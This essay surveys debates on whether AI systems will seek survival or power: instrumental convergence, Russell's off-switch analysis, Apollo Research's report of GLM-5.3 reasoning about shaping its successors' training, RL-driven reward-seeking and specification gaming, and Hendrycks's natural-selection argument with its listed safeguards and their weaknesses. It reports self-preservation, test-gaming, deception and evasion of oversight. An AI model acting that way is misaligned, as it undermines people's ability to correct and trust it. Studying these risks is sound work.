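A million copies of one set of weights are in the position of the encrypted nanodevices, because nothing distinguishes them for selection to act on. Variation enters when developers retrain a model, which is also when inheritance becomes less faithful. It does not vanish. The Chinese company Z.ai made its model GLM-5.3 by applying the training recipe of GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones later, even though the developers present their guidelines as provisional. Still, ten or twenty versions are far too few for blind selection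 to assemble a complicated survival instinct from nothing. (Some writers hold that AI undergoes natural selection all the same, an argument that Dan Hendrycks made at length in 2023.)

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can matter without building anything complex. If a nanodevice copies itself until a separate circuit stops it, a single error that breaks the circuit and one step of selection are enough for a disaster. A harmful disposition in an AI model could spread without any selection, because a company that installs the model on a million machines copies the disposition to all of them. Yudkowsky's conditions apply to selection, so they do not limit what engineers can build, deliberately or by mistake.

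### The case that unevolved minds would not seek power

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that machines may have no drive to survive, since natural selection did not give them one. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and hold that intelligence does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing, and intelligence served those goals as horns and claws do. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and people can choose the goals.

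Zador and LeCun suggest that people miss this because humans descend from violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in rank. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

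Steven Pinker had made a similar case in *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science in 2018. He traced the fear of a robot uprising to a muddled idea of intelligence, which he thought owed more to Nietzsche's will to power than to science. He also doubted that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet too foolish to understand what people meant by their instructions. Elsewhere he cited women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

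These comparisons show that a mind can be intelligent without craving rank, but they are weaker evidence about conflict, which can arise without that craving. Wild elephants in India do not seek to dominate people, yet they kill about 500 each year, mostly where farms and settlements have replaced forest and the elephants eat the crops. Pinker's example has a similar problem. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish found that between 1480 and 1913 European states went to war more often under queens than under kings. Part of the reason may be that rivals thought queens weak and attacked them, but that would still mean a ruler's circumstances can lead to war whatever her temperament.

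### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to Zador, LeCun and Pinker is that, although intelligence does not supply goals, nearly any goal would give a machine the same reasons to survive and gather resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because it cannot win games while it is off and can win more with more computing power. Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence.

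The British computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot with the single goal of fetching coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of delivering the coffee while it is running, and a 5 per cent chance that someone else will deliver it if it is off. Let *p* and *q* be those two chances, and *G* the value that the robot's programming places on the coffee arriving. Staying on is then worth

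(*p* − *q*) × *G*

which is 0.9*G*. Replace the coffee with a cure for malaria or a won chess game, and the result is still positive as long as *p* is greater than *q*. Nothing in the calculation refers to ancestors, fear or a wish to dominate. That is why Boudry and Friederich, who dispute the Darwinian argument about AI, set this one aside as outside the scope of their paper. Even if they are right that AI will not evolve selfishness, instrumental convergence could still hold.

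In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form. In a simple case, a machine can reach four final outcomes, of which one is being switched off and the other three require it to keep running. If its goals are drawn at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. If 99 outcomes require it to keep running and one is being switched off, the share is 99 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because developers do not draw goals at random and a trained model need not pursue any goal in the best possible way.

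Russell and LeCun argued about the coffee robot on Facebook in October 2019, soon after the *Scientific American* article appeared. Russell said that in a simple model where coffee is the only reward and a person might switch the robot off, the robot's best plan provably includes preventing that. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could correct mistakes as they found them. By then the disagreement was about whether designers will specify goals well, and whether they will be able to correct them when they don't, rather than about evolution.

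Russell did not think the problem insoluble either. In 2017 he and three colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Let *U* be the value to the owner of what the robot is about to do. If the robot goes ahead regardless, it expects to achieve the average of *U*. If it lets the owner decide, and she stops it whenever *U* is negative, it expects

E[max(*U*, 0)]

which is never less. Say there is a 70 per cent chance that the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 30 per cent chance that fetching it would do harm worth −2. Going ahead is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and letting her decide is worth 0.7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. The reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what she wants, or if she often makes bad decisions.

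In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell named the wider worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and gorillas now have little future except what humans allow them. People harmed gorillas without setting out to defeat them, by clearing forest for farms, digging mines and hunting for meat. The shortage of forest caused much of the remaining decline, as in the competition equations. But mountain gorillas increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, because governments and charities chose to protect them.

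The gorilla problem illustrates how much the weaker party depends on the stronger one's goals. It isn't evidence about which goals machines will have, because humans, the stronger party in that example, evolved by natural selection and machines did not. Conclusions about machines' goals have to rest on instrumental convergence, and on some reason to think that AI systems pursue goals at all.

### What training selects

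In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an American engineer who helped to found the Foresight Institute, denies that intelligent machines must compete with us. He argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, which training adjusts to reduce errors on a task, and on architectures, training procedures and data, which researchers keep if they produce useful results. It does not act on whole systems that live or die. Animals that failed to maintain themselves left no descendants, so every capacity that later animals inherited served survival. An AI system's training target does not include the system's own persistence, though the system may persist because people want to keep it. When one application calls on dozens of models, each for a moment, it is also unclear what counts as the system.

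Drexler argues that by default such systems show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. He points out that Bostrom's thesis covers only agents that act on final goals, not systems that merely reason about them, a condition that many later writers dropped. To keep systems from meeting that condition, he would divide large projects as organisations do. Some models would draw up plans, people would choose among them, other models would carry out limited tasks, and still others would check the results. He grants that this reduces the risk without removing it, and he worries more about systems that please people in ways that harm them.

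Drexler is right about the training target, but a system can acquire a disposition that nobody put in the target if the disposition helps to reach it. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that take many hours, and to complete them a model has to keep working towards one result despite obstacles. The LessWrong discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* calls this behaviour wanting, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. One participant agrees that language models seem to have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software gives them some. Companies now sell agents with such prompts and software, so Bostrom's condition may hold for the length of a job.

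Drexler himself lists ways in which systems could come to behave as if they had drives. He calls this "contingent agency", because it depends on design choices that people could make differently. One way is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. He calls another the mimicry channel. Language models learn from text by and about people, an evolved species whose members value their own survival and often seek power, and a model may reproduce those patterns when the context suggests them.

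### Imitation or disposition: the case of GLM-5.3

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, reported their findings in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts of standard tests, they found that the model occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. In some transcripts it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

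GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Højmark and Newman worried that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals through training. This behavior resembles what Omohundro predicted, since an agent with a goal has a reason to keep its successors from losing that goal. But the behavior was occasional, and a written chain of reasoning does not prove what caused an action.

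On one reading, the model is imitating its training text. The internet has many stories and essays about AIs that think about their own training, and a model trained on them may continue in the same style. In early 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported experimental evidence for an effect of this kind. Training language models on extra documents about misbehaving AIs made them behave worse, and training them on extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent.

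The other reading is that training has produced a real disposition. Højmark and Newman think the pattern most likely grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw such reasoning in its own models by the end of reinforcement learning, and some of it was so convoluted that researchers could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in training. A July 2026 study, summarised in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, found that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use on their commercial models increases reward-seeking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at specification gaming, where a model scores well by doing something its developers did not want. It found that training to reason raised the rate of such gaming by between 32 and 170 per cent in four pairs of open models.

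Both readings may be partly right, because reinforcement learning can amplify a habit that a model first learned by imitation. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task, and that cheating succeeds 90 per cent of the time and honest work 50 per cent. If developers repeatedly train the model to reproduce its successful attempts, it will cheat in about 17 per cent of attempts after one round and about 68 per cent after five. The selection term of the Price equation describes this change, with attempts in place of organisms, although no model has competed with another or left offspring. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs.

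Reinforcement learning has so far been shown to increase the pursuit of reward, but not of survival. Booth's November 2026 article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, says that models which had recently broken into a company's systems and tampered with government data did so to raise their test scores, not to dominate the world. That supports Zador and LeCun's view of machines' motives, but it also suggests that models can cause harm without seeking to dominate.

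Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects to calling any of this deception. He argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings deceives because its genes' future depends on the trick, whereas a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This holds for many deployed models, but GLM-5.3 was reasoning about training, where a model's conduct does affect what its successor will be like. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, plays down the distinction between role-play and the real thing. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he says that the source of behaviour that looks self-aware makes no difference. He is right if the aim is to prevent a harmful act today, but the source matters for predicting the next model or correcting this one, because changing the training text would cure imitation but might not cure a habit that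 rewards keep reinforcing.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two:

- Timing: imitation should appear before reinforcement learning begins, while a disposition that rewards create should grow as it proceeds.
- Training data: if developers remove the stories about AIs and their training, imitation should fade.
- Consistency: a disposition should persist across unrelated tasks and wordings, while imitation should depend on cues. Apollo's head says in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that current models do not really pursue coherent goals across contexts.
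- Cause: if researchers delete the reasoning from a transcript and the model still takes the same action, the reasoning was probably not what produced it.

Outsiders can run some of these tests on a finished model, but they need access to earlier versions to test timing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed to a pilot in which Apollo's staff will see training runs, rewards and reasoning, and can question intermediate versions of models. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may limit how much of the supporting evidence becomes public.

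## 2023: the argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that machines may have no drive to survive, because natural selection did not shape them. In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, argued that it will shape them after all. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons in four steps:

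1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection therefore acts on them.
2. Companies and militaries that give AI more autonomy beat those that hold back, so competition weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to advance themselves at people's expense.

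Earlier writers had worried about a single machine with an extreme goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks that such a machine would compete badly against rivals without such a goal. He worries instead about a large population of useful AI products. In the paper, he writes only that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) claims that it will dominate, although he still qualifies his premise with "may".

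### From drafting emails to running the company

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay for *Time*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It soon does this better than the staff, so the executive gives it the whole inbox and lets it spend the company's money. Months pass without an error, and checking its work starts to look like a waste of time. The executive then sets it broader tasks, such as designing the next product or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that hold back from using AI this way fall behind. Eventually the executive keeps the title but has little real power, and AI systems run the economy.

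In the longer version in his paper, companies also set their systems different limits. A careful company tells its system never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its system not to get caught. The less restricted system has more options, so it usually performs better and spreads. Later, AI systems design their own successors, and people lose influence over how those successors turn out. By then the systems help to run power grids and banks, so switching them off would be very disruptive.

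In Hendrycks's starkest example, commanders at war estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but they are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. They may well accept the risk, and the enemy's commanders may reason the same way.

This account of delegation is plausible, but it does not depend on Darwin's theory, since any manager who compares costs might act like the executive. It is less convincing about which systems benefit. The executive trusts the assistant because it has made no mistakes. An assistant that stole from the company would lose its access as soon as anyone noticed, so competition between companies favours systems that serve their owners, or at least seem to. People outside the company are in more danger, because owners have less reason to protect them.

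The danger depends partly on law enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company 30 and the fine is 200. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, breaking the rule is worth 30 − 20 = 10 on average, and the unscrupulous system has the advantage. If inspectors raise the chance to 20 per cent, it is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and the law-abiding system does better. Hendrycks anticipates part of this reply, pointing out that people have punished cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because clever cheats behave well whenever someone might catch them. So a high average detection rate is not enough if a system can tell where inspectors never look.

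### Whether the conditions for selection hold

AI systems easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Customers want different things, so developers build different systems and adapt them further. New systems inherit code, data and training methods from old ones, and a successful system attracts users and imitators. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, a much more widely used rival.

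The direction of selection is in doubt, although Hendrycks concludes that only its intensity is. In the invented example, assistants became less agreeable even though users preferred agreeable ones. In an appendix, he gives a stricter version of the conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, in which the next generation must also keep the variation "without developmental bias", meaning without a steady push in one direction. Developers who retrain each new model to be more honest supply such a push, so these conditions do not guarantee that dishonesty will spread, even if dishonest models sell well.

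Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly, since millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. That pace could be possible for systems that rewrite themselves without supervision, but the models that developers release have gone through few generations so far.

Hendrycks also considers the objection that people choose the systems. He argues that a company that picks the most competitive system has little real choice, and that nearly all commercial AI development is therefore already natural selection. Butler's tract-writer made the same point about Victorian manufacturers. Boudry and Friederich reply that people can breed AI as they have bred dogs, although a piece in Quillette (2026) agrees with Hendrycks about AI systems that reproduce without human supervision.

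### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls an agent's behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, but the lions need not want more descendants. He applies the same definition to AI, so a system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly even if it has no concept of humans.

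Hendrycks's use of "selfish" also covers the power loom and almost every other successful labour-saving machine, and people have kept control of those. A weaver replaced by a loom loses income, whereas a selfish trait in biology reduces others' chances of surviving or reproducing.

In his introduction, however, Hendrycks says that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This claim about motives does not follow from a claim about which AIs spread. An honest translation program could become popular, leave more copies than its rivals and put translators out of work. It would be selfish in the sense that applies to lions and looms, because it spreads at others' expense, yet its developers may have trained it to obey people in everything.

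Whether an AI has aims matters most for control. If a harmful program has no aims, people can withdraw it without resistance. Hendrycks warns that a highly intelligent system could foresee people's strategies and counteract them, but only a system that pursues aims would do so. He partly concedes this when he writes that the problem becomes especially hazardous if AIs intend to act selfishly. That intention might come from instrumental convergence or training, but selection for spread does not produce it by itself.

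Some of his examples are dangerous even without a motive. Systems that are hard to remove will tend to outlast those that are easy to remove. A chatbot that pleads with users not to switch it off may win defenders, whether or not it feels anything. Ray's parasites also had no motives, yet they spread and harmed their hosts. Selection could favour such traits in AI, but the traits would first have to arise and then get past developers and customers, many of whom would rather not buy software they cannot remove.

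It is also unclear whom a selfish AI would harm. AI systems compete mainly with other AI systems, as lions compete with lions, so the traits that spread might harm rival systems but not people. Hendrycks says that, for simplicity, he often calls AIs selfish if they help other AIs but not humans. This definition counts indifference to people as selfishness, but it doesn't establish whether selection would produce that indifference.

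### Why cooperation might fail

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks examines whether the same causes would work between humans and AIs. He thinks kinship would backfire. Humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, he writes, and would not want AIs to treat them as they treat cows. AIs would be much closer kin to one another and might favour their own kind. (He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the correct version supports him here too.)

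Reciprocity lasts only while each side can benefit the other, and a good reputation is useful only among those whose help is worth having. Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and that far more capable AIs might likewise gain little from cooperating with people.

Selection between groups would favour mixed teams of humans and AIs only if the humans contributed something. Hendrycks accepts that variety improves a group's decisions, but argues that a jury of adults and toddlers is no wiser than a jury of adults. Competition between groups can also make their members crueller to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

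He also does not trust intelligent machines to become moral by themselves. Expecting them to do so assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. An AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might replace people with machines that produced more of it from the same energy. One that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or lie but not care whether people lived well. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society without knowing one's own place in it, but people who try this rarely imagine that they might be a cow, and AIs might overlook people in the same way.

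These are good reasons not to rely on cooperation arising by itself. But the argument about reciprocity and much of the argument about groups assume that people will have nothing useful to offer, which is a claim about economics rather than biology.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and describes a weakness in each:

| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness he admits |
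|---|---|---|
| Better training objectives | Developers reward the behaviour they want | Systems exploit loopholes, or behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests |
| Moral parliament | The system simulates delegates for several moral theories, who bargain and vote | It makes catastrophe less likely but guarantees nothing |
| Honesty checks | Researchers compare a system's statements with its internal beliefs | A system that deceives itself could sincerely call a dangerous plan safe |
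| Artificial conscience | A separate module blocks immoral actions | The system might disable it, and selection would favour ways around it |
| Inspection | Researchers, or other AI systems, examine the network's inner workings | Networks may be too complex to understand |
| "Leviathan" | AIs and people band together against any AI that seeks power | It fails if one AI is stronger than the rest combined, and the AIs might collude against people |
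| Regulation and treaties | Governments approve systems before release, as they do aircraft | Competition within and between nations works against safety rules |

He recommends combining them, because one safeguard may catch what another misses. If each of five independent safeguards misses a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time, all five will miss it once in 3,125 cases. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a system that recognises when people are testing it might get past several of them for the same reason. The chance that all five miss it could then be much closer to 20 per cent.

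Hendrycks also wants governments and companies to cooperate so closely that they "extinguish competitive pressures". This would remove the cause of the problem, but it is the hardest remedy to achieve because the governments and companies are themselves the competitors. He advises against giving AIs rights for several decades and against building AIs that can suffer.

Unlike Moravec and Sutton, Hendrycks does not think that a fitter successor would be a better one. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar that now makes many of them ill, and it produces arms races that consume resources without leaving anyone better off. He suggests that AIs able to edit their own values might end up valuing only their own spread, because any that cared about something else would spread less. This resembles Bostrom's prediction about minds that do nothing but work. If AIs can suffer, this outcome would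 be as bad for them as for people.

### Cowen's objection

The American economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics have many models. He also objected to Hendrycks's examples, which include a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty. Cowen thought the cobra story was probably false.

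Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that, at least in the early days, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. People can also use contracts, as employers do with workers they cannot watch. For example, an owner can rent her shop to a manager for a fixed sum and let him keep the takings, which gives him every reason to work hard. A manager who dislikes risk will want a steady wage instead, and will work somewhat less hard. If an AI did no work at all, people would stop investing in it.

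Even a very simple model shows why pleasing people is not enough. Suppose an assistant's apparent quality is its real usefulness, *u*, plus its skill at flattery, *f*, and that users copy the assistants that seem best. Relative fitness is then

*w* = 1 + *k*(*u* + *f* − *m*)

where *m* is the average of *u* + *f*, and *k* measures how strongly users respond to apparent quality. If usefulness and flattery vary independently, the selection term of the Price equation is *k* Var(*u*) for usefulness and *k* Var(*f*) for flattery. Both increase. If usefulness has four times the variance of flattery, selection raises it four times as fast. But once all the assistants are about equally useful, users are choosing mainly between degrees of flattery. Cowen is therefore right that early selection favours useful systems. Hendrycks is right too, since he lists merely appearing useful among the traits that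 would spread.

The point about contracts applies more narrowly, because an AI has to want what the contract offers and someone has to be able to enforce it. Cowen limits both of his points to the early stages, and most of Hendrycks's argument concerns what happens later. Still, Cowen's demand for a model was fair, because verbal arguments alone cannot justify a figure like 80 per cent.

### Trade between unequal partners

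Many economists would describe the relation between humans and AI as trade rather than as a contest between species. A party that is worse at everything loses a contest but can still gain from trade, because the gains depend on comparative advantage, meaning how much of one thing each side gives up to make another.

| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 | 2 designs |
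| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 design |

The AI writes reports ten times as fast as the person and makes designs twenty times as fast. Suppose they trade at 1.5 designs for a report. The person spends an hour writing a report and exchanges it for 1.5 designs, when she could have made only 1 herself. Without trade, the AI could produce 1 report and 18 designs in that hour. With trade, it makes 20 designs, gives the person 1.5 of them for the report and keeps 18.5, so each side is half a design better off.

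If the AI becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 2 designs for each report it makes, and both sides still gain. The gain disappears only if the AI gives up as many designs per report as the person does, for instance if it can make 20 reports or 20 designs an hour.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith, applies comparative advantage to a world in which AI is better than people at everything. AI would still need computing power, which will always be limited. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour, but the total value is higher if she sees the patient and the computing power is used for engineering.

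People often say that humans would be to a superintelligent machine what ants are to humans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the reply that even such a machine has to choose how to use its time, so it could still benefit from trading with humans. This is also an answer to Hendrycks's comparison with ravens, since humans, unlike ravens, can write reports and keep to an agreed price.

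### When trade does not pay enough to live on

Comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side gains enough to live on. The person in the example earns 12 designs in an eight-hour day. She can live on that if a day's food and shelter cost 8 designs. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food and shelter cost 16 designs, she still gains from the trade but cannot live on it.

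Several economists have tried to work out what people would earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages there approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes ten units of computing power, and each unit could earn $5 elsewhere, an employer would pay up to $50 for that hour. If each unit could earn only 50 cents, the employer would pay no more than $5.

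Economists disagree about which is more likely. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than today if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. Smith, in Noahpinion, expects computing power to keep its value even when it is abundant, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it. According to an Econlib article, if computing power becomes cheap enough, the lowest wages will fall along with its price.

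Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how land could decide the matter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) In a standard model, output is

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is *a* × *Y*/*L*. Take 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as illustrative values for *a*, *b* and *c*. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, output rises about fourfold and the wage falls by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, output rises 7.9 times and the wage falls by only 21 per cent. A 26 per cent improvement in technology would cancel that fall.

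Epoch AI's author thinks that technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how far it can improve and the amount of land is fixed. He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model supports the direction of his argument but not those particular numbers.

### What happened to horses

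Horses were in a similar position when engines arrived. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, records that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by about 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that the number of farm tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when the census found about 4.1 million horses and mules. A 1943 study in the South found that replacing mules with tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some tasks. Between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses made animal food from about 40 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

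Horses kept some comparative advantage. They lasted longest in the South, on small cotton and tobacco farms whose owners could not afford a tractor. But by 1956 about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them fewer than ten days a year.

In England the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but that it "did not pay for their feed". Smith thinks feed mattered less, since food was getting cheaper, and blames the cost of city land for stables and of people's time to look after the animals. Both accounts imply that keeping a horse cost more than its work was worth.

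People owned both horses and engines, and they decided how many horses to breed and keep. Engines did not evolve by blind selection or compete with horses for oats. Horses, unlike people, had no property and no vote. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let people starve, and in 2026 he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. But he also worries that AI might one day own itself, and that its profits would then no longer go to people. People's protection therefore depends on keeping control of property and government, which Hendrycks's executive gives up one task at a time.

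## 2024: the reply that AI is bred, as dogs are

In a 2024 paper titled "The Selfish Machine?", Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but not that selection will therefore make the systems selfish. They argue that people decide which models to copy, much as farmers decided how many horses to breed and bred fewer once tractors did the work more cheaply. As long as people make that decision, they can pick obedient models, as dog breeders have picked obedient dogs.

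### Populations that are more or less Darwinian

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith proposed rating populations on several scales, including how accurately their members copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. If each scale is an axis, every population is a point in what he calls a Darwinian space. The paradigm cases, such as most animals, are in one region, where selection can build complicated organs. Marginal cases are further from that region. Boudry and Friederich's examples include empires, which grow without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread without mutating.

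| Scale | Most animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation, and the mixing of genes through sex | Mainly deliberate changes to data, training and design |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Anything from light retraining to a new design |
| Fidelity of copying | Very high, with rare errors | Exact for files, partial for retrained successors |
| Inheritance | Almost entirely from parents | From a company's earlier models and from its rivals |
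| Guidance by foresight | None in the wild | Developers predict effects and choose what to keep |

Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Since computers copy weights files exactly, nearly all the variation among AI models comes from deliberate changes. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear where the mutations in his account would come from.

They also argue that selection weakens when lineages borrow from one another. AI companies adopt each other's published methods, build on models others have released, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. But bacteria swap genes too, which has helped antibiotic resistance spread faster. When lineages mix, selection acts less on whole bacteria and more on the genes that move between them. A training method could spread through the whole industry in the same way, even if no single model had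 many descendants.

Another of Godfrey-Smith's scales measures whether a small change in an individual usually makes only a small difference to its success. When it does, selection can improve a design step by step. AI models are closer to animals on this scale than older software was. Random changes to ordinary machine code usually break the program, as Ray found, but slight random changes to a model's weights usually alter its behaviour only slightly. If models ever copied themselves with errors, selection would have many working variants to act on.

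Boudry and Friederich give most weight to developers' foresight, which guides what developers change and, more importantly, what they keep. Pigeon breeders could not produce a mutation at will, but they could wait for one they liked and breed from that bird. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that he is right about whether selection occurs but wrong about what it produces, because his evidence that it breeds selfishness comes almost entirely from wild animals.

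### What the evolving individual is

Fitness is a number of copies, so anyone who says that one AI is fitter than another has to say what they are counting. It could be the file of weights, which developers can duplicate exactly, or a running copy, which starts when a user opens a conversation and stops soon afterwards. Millions of running copies start and stop each day, but they have almost no heredity, because what one copy does rarely affects the next unless developers train on the transcript or the copy leaves notes for a later one. A product line, such as a company's successive chatbots, has heredity but few generations. Companies compete hard but, as Yudkowsky argued, pass on little of their character to new companies.

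Selection can favour different traits at each of these levels. A chatbot that keeps its users talking for hours gets far more running time than its rivals, but a company that charges a flat monthly fee loses money on every extra hour and may train the next version to be brief. "AI will become selfish" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker says whether the file, the running copy, the product line or the company is supposed to benefit.

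Biologists who describe genes as selfish mean only that some genes are copied more than others. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cunning manipulators that use floppy ears to trick people into breeding more spaniels. This description is not strictly false, but it adds nothing, because everyone knows that breeders chose the ears and why. The example also shows that a "selfish" gene can spread by making an animal gentle.

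In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugent (2025) objects to describing AI as a species at all. The paper examines evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, artificial life, and research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Nugent argues that biological words make AI systems look like separate, autonomous individuals, and so can mislead the public about both AI and evolution. Nugent would let researchers keep the analogy, but wants them to set limits to it and work with other disciplines.

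This criticism applies well to the phrase "AIs over humans", which suggests a contest between two species and leaves out the companies that own the AIs. It is weaker against the claim that selection acts on AI. Lewontin's conditions do not require a species, and slime moulds evolve even though biologists have trouble saying where one individual ends and the next begins.

### Who controls reproduction

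Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Dogs from a breeder qualify, but house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. A population goes feral when it escapes this control. By this standard, AI models were thoroughly domesticated in 2024, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

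Breeders can select against aggression, and they usually have. People kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least do not breed from it. In his plain-language account of the paper, Boudry compares this with how companies hurry to retrain a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife. In 2015, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos similarly predicted that systems even slightly better at serving people would multiply and take over.

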